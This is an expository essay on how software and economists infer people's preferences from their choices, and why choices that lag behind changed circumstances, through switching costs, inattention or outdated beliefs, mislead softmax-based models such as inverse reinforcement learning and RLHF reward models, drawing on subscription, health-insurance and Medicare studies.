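# Learning human preferences from choices that lag behind changed circumstances

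## How preferences are inferred from choices, and when a choice lags

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists have used it since the 1930s to study consumers. Engineers now use it to build software that acts on people's behalf. For example, shopping sites rank products by past clicks, navigation apps learn which roads drivers favour, and chatbot developers train their models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. These uses all assume some link between wanting and choosing, usually that people pick what they want most at that moment, give or take some error.

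A choice no longer shows what someone prefers when they haven't updated it since their circumstances changed. People stay on a phone plan that suited a job they have left, or keep a newspaper subscription they took out for a relative who has moved away. Software that treats such choices as evidence of current preferences learns what used to suit the person.

### Revealed preference and the reward function

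In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study preferences without asking people about them. If a shopper can afford both a and b and takes a, she has revealed a preference for a over b. To be consistent, she should not take b on another day when she can still afford a, as long as her preferences stay the same. But a choice shows at most what someone wanted when she made it, so concluding that she wants the same thing a year later requires an extra assumption.

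Economists usually also treat revealed preferences as a guide to people's welfare. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, the person's actual interests. They are willing to equate the two when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but not when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, because workers on average tell surveyors that such stock is less risky than a diversified fund. Her choice probably reflects some confusion about risk as well as her tastes.

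Machine learning researchers represent a person's preferences as a reward function, which gives situations and actions numerical scores based on what the person wants. Economists call much the same thing a utility function. A reward function is more useful to a machine than a list of past choices because it also covers situations the person has never faced.

### The softmax rule

A reward function predicts nothing until someone adds a choice model, the rule that links rewards to behaviour. The simplest such rule is that people always take the option with the highest score, but one exception refutes it and real people supply exceptions daily. Most work therefore uses the softmax rule, under which better options are chosen more often but not always:

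P(a) ∝ exp(u(a))

Here u(a) is the score of option a, and P(a) is the probability that the person chooses it. With only two options, A and B, dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = u(A) − u(B).

If someone chooses A over B nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so the implied gap in utility is ln 9, about 2.2. Eight times in ten would give ln 4, about 1.4, and an even split would give zero. The calculation gives only the gap, so scores of 2.2 and 0 fit the choices as well as scores of 102.2 and 100.

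The randomness has more than one interpretation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both the economic and the machine learning versions of the rule. In the economic version, the person always takes the best option, but the observer cannot see part of her reward on each occasion, such as the effect of a craving or a bad mood. If those hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, her choices look to the observer exactly like softmax. Other researchers use the same formula to model a person who makes mistakes. Many versions add a parameter β for how closely choices follow the scores, P(a) ∝ exp(βu(a)). Choice is nearly perfect when β is large and close to a coin toss when β is near zero. The calculation above set β to 1. With β at 0.5, the same nine choices in ten would imply a gap of about 4.4.

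### Where machines use the rule

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. The researcher specifies the possible situations, or states, the actions available in each, and how actions lead from one state to the next, then looks for a reward function that would make the recorded actions likely. Since actions have later consequences, the score in the softmax rule becomes the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that fitted travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate,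 2023) lists the three choice models in common use. In the first, the person acts optimally. The second is softmax, and the third is a related model in which the person also gains something from varying her behaviour. In the standard set-up, the reward function never changes and the person follows a stationary policy, meaning that the probability of each action depends only on the current state.

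IRL can learn preferences from an imperfect demonstrator. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) inferred a suboptimal agent's preferences while treating the noise level in its choices as unknown. The inferred preferences were accurate enough to compute behaviour that served the agent's own preferences better than its actual behaviour did. This would be useful for an assistant, but it depends on people making the kinds of mistakes the choice model describes.

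Reward models do a similar job for language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard recipe: annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. In one of their examples the prompt asks who the South African president is. One system answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred the second answer. Training then adjusts a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x so that the marked winners become likely, using

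P(winner preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)))).

This formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, is the softmax rule for two options. It includes a prompt and two answers but no date or annotator, and Liu and colleagues point out that it assumes every annotator judges by the same underlying preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses one reading of the procedure, in which developers learn the reward function a person has at the start and use it to score everything the system does later.

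Recommender systems mostly learn from clicks, views and purchases. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) classes this as a form of revealed preference, and adds that the industry has largely dropped users' own ratings because they predicted behaviour less well. The recommender in *IncVNM* (2026), for example, treats the order of a user's clicks on a product list as a ranking, with each clicked product at least as good as the next one clicked, and fits a utility function to the resulting pairs. Even recommenders that don't use the softmax formula give higher scores to what people choose more often or sooner. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that matrix factorisation, a well-known method that works from a table of users' ratings of items, treats the table as fixed over time. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) warns that a pick from a list also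 reflects factors such as the item's position on the page and its popularity, some of which the recommender itself causes.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave these practices a common form by treating many kinds of human feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. The practices share the assumptions that the reward function stays fixed while the data accumulate and that the person responds to current conditions. The second assumption requires that she considers all her options every time, knows what each would bring her, and faces no penalty for changing course unless the modeller has written one into the reward. Economists call the strong form of this knowledge, in which beliefs match the true probabilities, rational expectations. A careful modeller can relax any of these assumptions, but the usual methods do not.

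### Current preference and lagging choice

A person's current preference is what she would choose now if she were paying attention, had correct information, and faced no cost of switching. A choice lags when it differs from that preference because she made it to suit earlier circumstances and has not revised it.

Many old choices do not lag. Someone who has bought the same bread for twenty years, and would pick it again after a careful look at the shelf, still prefers that bread. Some bad choices do not lag either, because they never made sense in any earlier circumstances, as when a worker misjudges her employer's stock from the day she buys it. A lagging choice can also be sensible if switching is more trouble than it is worth. The definition leaves out the trouble of switching in order to separate wanting an option from wanting to avoid the effort of changing it.

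Current preference is a counterfactual, so purchase logs do not record it. It is also less demanding than some related concepts. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with considered ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Current preference concerns the existing options and does not require self-control. Unlike normative preferences, it is not meant to represent a person's true interests.

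The nearest thing in practice is an active choice, one the person had to make, as opposed to a passive choice, which continues what was already there. Retirement plans show how much the difference can matter. Beshears and colleagues report on four American companies that changed the default for new employees. When employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan, between 25% and 43% had enrolled six months after hire. When employees who did nothing were enrolled automatically, between 86% and 96% were in the plan at that point. Under the softmax rule, the enrolment rates under the first default imply a utility gap between −1.1 and −0.3, a mild dislike of the plan, and those under the second imply a gap between 1.8 and 3.2, a marked liking for it. It is hard to believe that the plan's value to workers changed that much. At a firm that told new employees to decide within 30 days, about 95%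 did so, and enrolment was between the levels under the two defaults, slightly closer to the level under automatic enrolment.

New employees have no earlier choice that could have become outdated, so these figures measure passivity, not lag. But lagging choices are very often passive too, so estimates based on them can be distorted in the same way.

### A weekly grocery order

Suppose a woman orders groceries every week from one of two services, A or B. She settled on A when it suited her household, but the household has since changed and B now appears to suit her better. After a week with A, she still orders from A again 90% of the time.

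An observer who puts that 90% into the softmax rule gets a utility gap of 2.2 in favour of A. If she would choose B after looking carefully, the estimate has the wrong sign. The error can't be detected from how well the model fits because, as Rawat and Rust remark, one can always reproduce the behaviour perfectly by taking the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as the reward. More data will not help much either, because another year of orders at the same rate would make the estimate more precise without establishing what it measures.

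Several things could explain her choice. Switching may be a chore, because she would have to open a new account and rebuild her saved shopping list. She may not have thought about switching. She may believe that B is still expensive, as it was when she last compared prices. She may open A's app out of habit, before considering her options. Or she may prefer A for a reason the observer missed, such as better fruit, in which case her choice reflects her current preference and does not lag.

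Any of these could produce the 90%, and so could a mixture, so telling them apart takes further evidence. How best to help her depends on which explanation is right. An assistant's offer to set up the new account is useful if switching is the obstacle, and a fresh price comparison is useful if her beliefs are out of date, but both are a nuisance if she prefers A.

### Changed circumstances, changed tastes and old records

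In the example, the change in the woman's household is a change of circumstances. She values the same things in a grocery service as before, but B now provides more of them. If she had given up meat instead, her tastes would have changed, and the same basket would be worth less to her even with the same household. Choices can also lag behind a change of taste, for much the same reasons. For example, the sausages may stay on her saved list for a month after she stops eating meat.

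Most of the AI literature on changing preferences is about changes in people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. They ask whether the assistant should serve her earlier or her later preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system aligned to a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent her longer-term commitments. Both problems would remain even if people's choices never lagged behind their circumstances.

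Outdated records are a different problem from a lagging choice. Suppose the woman switched to B in May, but her assistant's order history ends in March. Her choice is current, so newer data would fix the problem. If her choice were lagging, newer data would only add more orders from A.

These cases are easy to confuse from the outside, especially when a system influences its users. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), better predictions from a recommender that keeps learning are hard to interpret. The system may have come to know its users better, their preferences may have shifted, or its recommendations may have trained them to behave in ways that score well on its objective.

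### Random error and temptation

Random error makes people give different answers to the same question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking about 400 participants, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Every session included the same six comparisons twice. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Some of these changes reflected a real shift in how participants decided, such as weighing fewer factors in later sessions, and some looked like noise. The grocery orders show nearly the opposite pattern, in which the answer stays the same each week although the question has changed.

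Beshears and colleagues note that when errors in people's choices average out to roughly zero, the behaviour of a large group still provides information about what its members want. Errors caused by lag do not average out, because lag always pulls choices towards the old option.

Adjusting the noise parameter β cannot account for this either. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β, which treats people as more rational than they are, is particularly harmful, and that a softmax model with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases. This supports the simple rule, but the rule still fails in the grocery case. If B has the higher score, the softmax rule puts the probability of choosing A below one half for every positive β. Even extreme noise only brings it up towards one half, so the rule cannot produce a 90% rate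 of choosing A.

Temptation is a conflict between what someone plans and what she does when the moment comes. Beshears and colleagues illustrate it with an investment that takes away 4 units of well-being and returns 6 one period later. The person deciding gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. In advance, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so she values the investment at −2 + 3 = 1 and plans to make it. When the time comes, the loss counts in full, the value falls to −4 + 3 = −1, and she backs out. Her information is up to date and she is paying attention, but she still judges the investment differently at the two times. If the woman with the grocery order adds the ice cream she had sworn off the night before, the ice cream is her current preference as defined above, though perhaps not her considered one.

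Temptation can still cause lag, because switching is a chore that is easy to put off. At one company in the same paper, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of that group planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

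## Switching costs and inattention

The woman with the weekly grocery order may be staying with A because changing services is too much trouble, or because she has not thought about changing. Economists call both inertia and have a standard model for each. In both models, people can keep an old choice long after their circumstances change, but what we can infer from that choice about their current preference depends on which model is right.

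### Staying because switching is a chore

A switching cost is the money, time or effort it takes to change from one option to another. Suppose B is now worth g more to the woman than A, and her switching cost is k. She leaves A only if g is greater than k. If she were already with B, she would go back to A only if g fell below −k. When g is between −k and k, she stays where she is, and economists call this range the band of inaction. Small changes in g within the band don't affect what she does, but one more small change that takes g past the edge can make her switch completely.

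Inside the band, her choice depends on where she started. The softmax rule can include this if the modeller adds k to the score of whichever option the person has now. For someone who has A,

ln(P(stay with A) / P(switch to B)) = u(A) − u(B) + k.

The woman stays with A 90% of the time, so the left side is 2.2. If k is 3, then u(A) − u(B) is −0.8 and she would rather have B. A neighbour with the same tastes who started with B would stay with B about 98% of the time. An observer who leaves out k would conclude that the woman clearly prefers A and the neighbour strongly prefers B. Each estimate is wrong by k, in favour of whichever option the person has now.

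The band gets wider when the future is uncertain. Suppose switching costs $60 in either direction, and the woman will need groceries delivered for another ten months. If she knows that B will save her $10 a month, switching now gains her $100 − $60 = $40. Waiting a month would reduce that gain by $10 with no benefit, so she switches now.

Now suppose B saves her $10 this month, but its prices are about to change. From next month B will either save her $30 a month or cost her $10 a month more than A, with equal chances. The average saving is still $10 a month. If she switches now and the prices go the wrong way, she will pay $60 to go back, since staying with B would lose her $90. Her expected gain from switching now is

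−60 + 10 + ½ × 270 − ½ × 60 = $55.

If she waits a month and switches only if the news is good, her expected gain is ½ × (270 − 60) = $105, so she waits. With these prospects, switching at once would make sense only if B saved her more than $60 in the first month. She would wait even if she didn't mind risk, because waiting lets her avoid a mistake that is expensive to undo.

An observer who ignores this will overestimate the switching cost. He sees her pass up an average saving of $100 and concludes that switching must cost her more than $100, when it costs $60.

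### Staying because the question has not come up

Inattention means not considering the decision at all in a given period, so that the present option continues by default. In the simplest model, a person reconsiders with probability λ (lambda) in each period and otherwise carries on as before. If p is the probability that she chooses A when she does reconsider, then

P(stay with A) = (1 − λ) + λp.

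If λ is 0.15, a 90% rate of staying implies that p is one third, so when she pays attention, she picks B twice as often as A. At any λ below 0.2, p is less than one half, so she prefers B. λ can't be below 0.1 in this model, because she leaves A 10% of the time and can only leave when she pays attention. If λ is 1, p is 0.9 and she prefers A.

An observer who ignores inattention treats every order as evidence of a preference for A. He will also be far too confident, because he counts 52 decisions in a year of orders when, with λ at 0.15, there are about eight.

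λ also determines how long choices lag. A person takes 1/λ periods on average to reconsider, or just under seven weeks in this example. If her circumstances change more often than that, her choices may never catch up.

The two models differ most in what they imply about a long-standing choice. If the woman faces a switching cost but checks every week, each order from A is a real decision, and it shows that B is not better than A by more than k. If she is inattentive, an order she did not think about sets no such limit, because she would still order from A even if B had become much better.

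### Ten subscriptions and a replaced card

Most subscriptions renew every month unless the customer cancels. But when a bank replaces the customer's payment card, she usually has to give the seller the new card details or the subscription ends. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used these replacements to study ten large American subscription services, including entertainment, security, retail and newspaper services.

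Their data came from a payment card network and ran from August 2017 to December 2021. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years each, all on accounts whose holders received a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. In an ordinary month, about 2% of the original subscribers left. In the two months around a card replacement, about 8% left each month. The drop in subscribers was similar whether the new card came early or late.

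A general move to other cards, subscriptions included, is unlikely to explain the drop. Spending on the accounts dipped briefly around the time the card was replaced, but purchases of groceries and petrol then recovered fully, so most people seem to have kept using the account.

Einav and colleagues then fitted both models to each service. In each model, v is the value of the service to a subscriber minus its monthly price, and it changes from month to month according to

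v(this month) = ρ × v(last month) + a random shock.

For most services they estimated ρ to be close to 1, so v drifts with little tendency to return to any particular level. Subscribers look no further ahead than the current month, so the band of inaction does not widen. In the inattention model, a subscriber checks with probability λ in an ordinary month, and always checks when her card is replaced. When she checks, she cancels if v is negative. In the switching-cost model, she checks every month. Cancelling in an ordinary month incurs the switching cost k, so she leaves only if v is below −k. After a card replacement, renewing incurs k, so she stays only if v is above k.

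The average estimate of λ was 0.18 a month, with a range from 0.04 to 0.50. At 0.18, about 30% of subscribers would go six months without considering the subscription. At 0.04, more than half would go a year. The estimated switching costs were also large. For the median service, k was 0.8 times the average net value that new subscribers got from the service, and for three services it was at least three times that value.

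To find out how much inertia was worth to the sellers, Einav and colleagues simulated ten years of renewals by existing subscribers. The table gives their results for three of the ten services, which they identify only by letter, and the average for all ten services.

| Service | Monthly attention (λ) | Extra revenue, inattention model | Extra revenue, switching-cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.50 | 14% | 17% |
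| B | 0.18 | 230% | 259% |
| I | 0.04 | 116% | 213% |
| Average of ten | 0.18 | 87% | 120% |

Service B gained the most in both models, although its subscribers were about as attentive as the average subscriber. They were barely interested in it when they signed up, so most of them soon stopped wanting it. In the inattention model they stayed for about 14 months on average, compared with 4 months if they had checked every month. So the lag depends on how quickly people's reasons for a choice disappear as well as on how often they check.

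The 120% figure overstates how much of the revenue comes from people who no longer want the service. It compares a world in which cancelling takes effort with one in which the subscription lapses every month unless the customer makes the effort to renew, and in the second world some people give up a service they would have liked to keep. Both averages also hold the original set of subscribers fixed, though some people may foresee their own inertia and not sign up.

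With only three adjustable numbers per service, both models match the 66 monthly retention rates well. They fit about equally well for half of the services, and the inattention model fits slightly better for the rest. Services with lower estimated attention also tend to have higher estimated switching costs, with a correlation of −0.92. Einav and colleagues say that they cannot tell the two causes apart with their data. This is because a card replacement both makes the subscriber think about the subscription and moves the effort from cancelling to renewing.

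They suspect that inattention matters more than switching costs, but call their evidence circumstantial. It includes a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

What a cancellation shows about preferences depends on whether inattention or switching costs kept people subscribed. If it was inattention, people who cancel when their card is replaced no longer want the service at its price, and an observer can treat the replacement as the moment when they reveal their current preferences. If it was switching costs, some of them still want the service, but not enough to type in a new card number. An observer who interpreted their cancellations in the same way would replace a bias towards keeping the subscription with a bias towards dropping it.

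The models also give nearly the same forecast for a rule requiring customers to make an active choice every six months. The rule would cut the extra revenue by 45% in the inattention model and by 48% in the switching-cost model. But the models differ on whether customers would be better off, because the rule would remind inattentive people to cancel things they don't want but give more paperwork to people who find it a burden.

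### New and existing employees

The two causes are easier to separate in health insurance. People usually keep last year's plan unless they act, but researchers can often observe people who had to choose. They can also estimate how much money each person loses by staying.

Handel (2011), in *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large American firm between 2004 and 2009. During that period the firm replaced its health plans and required every employee to choose from five options, with no default. In later years, employees who did nothing kept the plan they had. Premiums changed so much in those years that many would have gained by switching.

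New employees still had to choose a plan when they joined, so their choices reflected current prices. Handel compared them with otherwise similar employees hired earlier. The earlier hires were in markedly different plans, which reflected the prices when they chose. The new employees probably picked what the earlier hires would have picked if choosing afresh, so the comparison comes close to observing lagging choices directly.

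A second test, which does not depend on comparing different people, uses price changes that made one plan worse than another for some groups of employees, whatever happened to their health. Most of the people in the worse plan stayed in it. A stable taste for that plan is a poor explanation, because the alternative had become better in every respect that Handel could measure.

Handel then estimated a switching cost in dollars. He assumed that this cost was zero in the year when all employees had to choose a plan, and that in other years it made every plan except their current one less attractive. The average was $2,032 per family, compared with total employee spending of about $4,500. It was $751 higher for employees who covered a dependant than for single employees, and $551 lower for those who had signed up for a flexible spending account, a tax-free account for medical bills that employees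 have to set up themselves.

Handel's model uses a single amount, $2,032, to represent everything that keeps people in their old plan, including not having thought about changing. It is hard to believe that the trouble of changing plans accounts for all of it. Handel says that distinguishing the sources matters for choosing a particular policy, but he doesn't attempt it. The figure is best read as the payment that would produce the same behaviour in fully attentive people.

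### Splitting attention from choice

Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate both causes together in *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*. Medicare Part D is the American public programme of prescription drug insurance, mainly for people over 65. Members typically choose from about 50 plans offered by private insurers. Each autumn they can change plan without a fee, and a government website will calculate what their prescriptions would cost under each one. Only about 10% switch in a given year.

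The model has two stages. In the first, a person pays attention with a probability that depends on her recent experience. If she doesn't, she keeps her plan. If she does, she goes on to the second stage, where she compares all the plans by a version of the softmax rule that gives her current plan a bonus. Dividing this bonus by the weight she puts on premiums gives her switching cost in dollars.

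Someone who keeps her plan looks the same in the data whatever her reason, so researchers need extra information to separate the stages. Heiss and colleagues used two kinds. First, people who were new or whose plan had closed had no plan to fall back on, so they had to pay attention. Second, for everyone else, the researchers assumed that different facts matter at different stages. Changes to a person's own plan, which her insurer describes in a letter each autumn, can prompt her to think about switching. Differences between her plan and the others can affect her only once she has started looking.

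Heiss and colleagues estimated that a person with a plan to fall back on was attentive 32% of the time on average. A $100 rise in the plan's annual premium increased that probability by 10.4 percentage points. Developing a condition that needs expensive drugs had little or no effect, although it is a good reason to compare plans.

Without the attention stage, the model gave an average switching cost of more than $1,000. Adding the stage reduced it to about $660, still more than the average annual premium of about $550. Letting people differ in how attentive they were reduced it further. The fullest model also lets switching costs vary with how carefully a person makes decisions, and its estimates were close to zero for the most careful people and very large for the least careful. Very large costs for people who hardly ever switch may again be a sign that something other than the trouble of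 switching keeps them where they are.

Misidentifying why people rarely switch leads to large errors about what would help. In the model without an attention stage, removing switching costs would raise the annual switching rate from 10.4% to 85.5%. In the fullest model, it would raise the rate to only 28.8%, because most people would still not be looking. Making everyone attentive but leaving switching costs in place would raise it to 25.5%.

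The near tie between these last two figures depends on the details of the model. An earlier draft with the same title (Heiss, McFadden and colleagues, 2016) used the same Medicare records and found that forcing attention would do much more than removing switching costs. Even in the later version, forced attention would raise the rate to almost 68% if switching costs did not vary with how careful people are. The evidence that both causes operate is therefore stronger than the evidence on their relative size.

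The split also relies on the assumption about which facts matter at which stage. A premium rise might prompt someone to compare plans, but it might also annoy her and make her like her current plan less, in which case some of what the model counts as attention is really preference. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, point out that Drake, Ryan and Dowd relied on a similar assumption to separate the sources of inertia in the market where Americans buy their own health insurance.

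### Randomly assigned plans

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues avoided this assumption by studying people whose default changed. They looked at low-income members of Medicare Part D, for whom the programme picks a plan at random from those it fully subsidises. Members can refuse the plan or switch to another in any month. Only 16% rejected their first assigned plan, and within five years 45% had made an active choice.

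Every year some of these plans raise their premium above the subsidy. When this happens, the programme moves the members it had placed there to another randomly chosen plan unless they object. If the premium stays just below the subsidy, members who do nothing stay where they are. Insurers set their premiums before they know the exact subsidy, so whether a plan ends up just above or just below it is largely luck.

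Fewer than 1% of members below the line changed plan, compared with about 97% above it, nearly all of whom changed because they had done nothing. They could have kept their old plan for a few dollars a month. To test whether this small charge had made them leave, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues looked at people who had chosen the same plans themselves, and whom the programme therefore left in place. Their switching rate rose by about 20 percentage points at the line, so the charge explains at most about a quarter of the effect.

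This rules out one kind of switching cost, the nuisance of adapting to a new plan's rules and list of covered drugs, as the main explanation. Members who had been staying to avoid that nuisance should have objected when the programme moved them to a new plan. Another kind of cost is the effort of taking any action at all. A person who hates paperwork will accept whichever option needs no form. The subscription model includes this kind of cost, since k applies to cancelling in one month and to renewing in another. Researchers cannot distinguish it from inattention by changing the default.

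To test whether the effort of making an active choice held people back, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared members who were assigned better or worse plans by luck. Some plans covered nearly all the drugs a member had been taking, and others left out many of them. Members assigned to the worst-fitting fifth of plans reduced their drug spending by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for the rest. If effort was what held people back, many more members in the worst-fitting plans should have made an active choice, but the share who did was only about 2 percentage points higher.

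The result was similar for the tenth of members whose available plans differed most. Among those who got one of the best-fitting plans, and so had almost nothing to gain by acting, 3.4% made an active choice. Those who got one of the worst lost about $1,112 worth of drugs. They could have returned to their old plan for at most $72 a year, a net gain of $1,040, yet only 7.6% made an active choice.

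### What a flat response implies

Suppose everyone is attentive and people differ only in how much effort it takes them to act. Everyone whose effort cost is below the possible gain will act, so the share who act at each level of gain shows how costs vary across the population. The Medicare figures would then mean that 3.4% of people have almost no cost, 4.2% have a cost between zero and $1,040, and 92.4% have a cost above $1,040. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues find this distribution implausible, though they can't rule it out. They also assumed that a dollar's worth of drugs is worth a dollar to the member. If it is worth less, the costs needed to explain the behaviour are smaller and more plausible.

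Brot-Goldberg and colleagues also tested the account by looking at how 32,852 people whose plans had closed had entered the old plan and then the new one. If each person's cost stays the same from year to year, only about 4% should have made an active choice on one occasion but not the other, but 26.5% did. The researchers estimate that two thirds of the variation in attention comes from temporary changes within the same person, and one third from lasting differences between people.

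Switching costs that vary over time could produce the same pattern. Someone might be too tired to deal with insurance one year and have the energy for it the next. But she would have to be tired enough to give up hundreds of dollars' worth of medicine. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues also remark that such a model is effectively the same as one with random attention.

So a pure switching-cost account does badly here. This matters for preference inference because the account would limit how wrong an old choice can be. If people act whenever the gain exceeds k, an assistant that knows k can be confident that its user's current plan is at most k worse than the best one. But if attention comes and goes regardless of the stakes, the assistant can't infer that a plan is tolerable just because the user has kept it.

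These were poor and often ill people over 65, who may find such decisions harder than most. Liu and Zou (2026), in *Little Learning, Large Inertia*, studied a whole country. Everyone in Switzerland must buy basic health insurance, and the law fixes what it covers. Adults choose one of six deductibles, from 300 to 2,500 Swiss francs, which is the amount they pay themselves each year before most of the cover begins. For a wide range of attitudes to risk, the lowest deductible is best for people with high medical costs and the highest is best for everyone else. Liu and Zou therefore count choosing any of the other four as a mistake.

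They compared 45,033 people who entered the system in 2018, and so had to choose, with the same number of existing members of similar age, sex, region and health. In 2019, 11% of the newcomers and 25% of the existing members had one of the four mistaken deductibles. The newcomers could have saved an average of about 260 francs a year by choosing differently, and the existing members about 386.

Only part of this difference is lag. Liu and Zou could not observe the existing members' original choices, so some of those members may have chosen badly at the start and never corrected the mistake, which is inertia but not a lagging choice. The newcomers are also mostly recent immigrants, who may differ from long-term residents in ways that the matching missed, so Liu and Zou treat the gap in choice quality as an upper bound on the effect of inertia.

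Unlike the low-income Medicare members, Swiss members were more likely to switch when they could save more. Each additional 1,000 francs of possible savings raised the chance of switching by 5 to 8 percentage points. The relationship also held when Liu and Zou compared the same person in different years, so it isn't only that careful people happen to face larger savings. But switching stopped rising once the possible saving reached about 700 francs, the midpoint among those who could gain. Liu and Zou say the switching rate levels off at around 10% a year, but the scale of their chart stops at 5%, so the ceiling may be lower.

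A combination of the two models would produce this shape. Suppose that a share λ of people pay attention in a given year, and that those people switch if the saving exceeds their switching cost. The switching rate then rises with the saving until the saving exceeds nearly all of the attentive people's costs, and levels off at λ. On this reading, switching costs matter for small savings, and inattention explains why most people pass up large ones.

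The simple model keeps λ constant, but λ may fall the longer someone has had a plan. Among existing Swiss members, older people switch less than younger ones, whereas among newcomers the rate is similar at nearly all ages. Liu and Zou conclude that years of automatic renewal, not age itself, make people passive. However, the newcomers' switching rates do not show attention fading. Their rate of first-time switching was 2.7% in the first year and between 4.3% and 4.6% in each of the next three. If renewal makes people passive, it must do so either almost at once or over more than four years.

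Other Medicare evidence is more favourable to consumers. Ketcham, Lucarelli and Powers (2015), in *Paying Attention or Paying Too Much in Medicare Part D*, followed a large sample of members from 2006 to 2010. By the end, half were no longer in their original plan. People switched in response to higher costs in their existing plan, saved money by switching, and did not become less responsive over time. An annual switching rate of about 10% can add up to a lot of switching, and some lagging choices are corrected. But not everyone who left their first plan had decided to leave. Heiss and colleagues, in a 2016 draft, cite a count showing that seven in ten people who stayed in the programme throughout the same period never switched voluntarily.

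### When attention itself is costly

Defenders of the cost account reply that paying attention also takes effort, and a sensible person does not make that effort for every decision. Economists call this rational inattention. On this view, people decide whether to look for a saving based on how much they expect to gain, because they can't know its actual size until they look. Someone who expects to save $20 will not spend an evening comparing plans, so she will miss a saving of $1,000 as easily as one of $50. The theory therefore predicts a weak response to the real stakes when people have little idea what those stakes are.

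Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015 how such a person would choose, if the cost of information is proportional to how much it reduces her uncertainty. With two options, the result is

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = ln(P₀(A) / P₀(B)) + (u(A) − u(B)) / μ.

Here μ (mu) measures how hard it is for her to get information. P₀(A) is how often she would choose A, averaged over all the situations she considers possible, and P₀(B) is the same for B. If μ is small, the second term dominates and she nearly always picks the better option. If μ is large, she mostly picks the option that usually works.

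This formula can explain the woman's grocery orders. Suppose that μ is 1 and that, given what she believed before checking, she would choose A 18 times as often as B. If B is now better by 0.7, the odds of choosing A fall from 18 to 1 to about 9 to 1, which gives her 90% rate of ordering from A. The first term in the formula appears where the switching cost k did earlier, so an observer who has only her orders can't tell the two apart. Jakub Steiner, Colin Stewart and Matějka later extended the theory to repeated decisions in changing circumstances, and showed that even a person who uses her attention as well as possible reacts late to changes.

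Some of the Medicare evidence supports this account, because members responded far more to information that took less effort to find. The autumn letter to members shows premium changes in a summary table but puts detailed changes to the list of covered drugs in an appendix. Heiss and colleagues found that a change to the drug list that would cost the member $100 raised the probability of attention by only 0.9 percentage points, less than a tenth of the effect of a $100 rise in the premium.

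The low-income members' behavior is harder to explain by rational inattention. Many of them found out at the pharmacy that their new plan did not cover their medicine, so they learned something about the stakes without looking. They also did not need to compare dozens of plans, because they could return to the old one, which they knew covered their drugs. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues count rational inattention among the cost-based theories, so their estimate that most members would need a cost above $1,040 applies to it too. They suggest that some members misunderstood their situation. These members may not have known that they could switch in any month, that they could switch at all, or that other plans covered different drugs. Members who believed they had no alternative would not have looked for one, however much they were losing.

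## Outdated beliefs

Some of the low-income Medicare members may have stayed in their plans because of a mistaken belief, such as not knowing that they could leave. An outdated belief is one that was once true or reasonable and that the person has not updated. The woman with the weekly grocery order may consider both services every Sunday and find switching easy, yet still order from A because she remembers last year's price for B. She is choosing sensibly based on a price that is no longer correct, so she picks the wrong service.

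Beliefs can stay outdated because people don't pay attention, or because acting on a belief may keep a person from finding out that it is wrong. The woman would see B's new prices if she opened B's app, but she doesn't open it because she thinks B is expensive.

### Inferring preferences and beliefs together

In its simplest form, the softmax rule gives each option a score u(a), as if the person knew exactly what she would get. To allow for false beliefs, the modeller replaces this with an expected score. If s is a possible state of the world, such as a price that B might charge, and p(s) is the probability the woman gives it, then summing over all the states gives

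EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s),

P(a) ∝ exp(β × EU(a)).

Her choices now depend on p as well as u, so the observer has to infer the two together:

P(u, p | choices) ∝ P(choices | u, p) × P(u, p).

For each combination of preferences and beliefs, the observer estimates how likely it was to produce the choices he saw, and multiplies this by how plausible the combination was beforehand.

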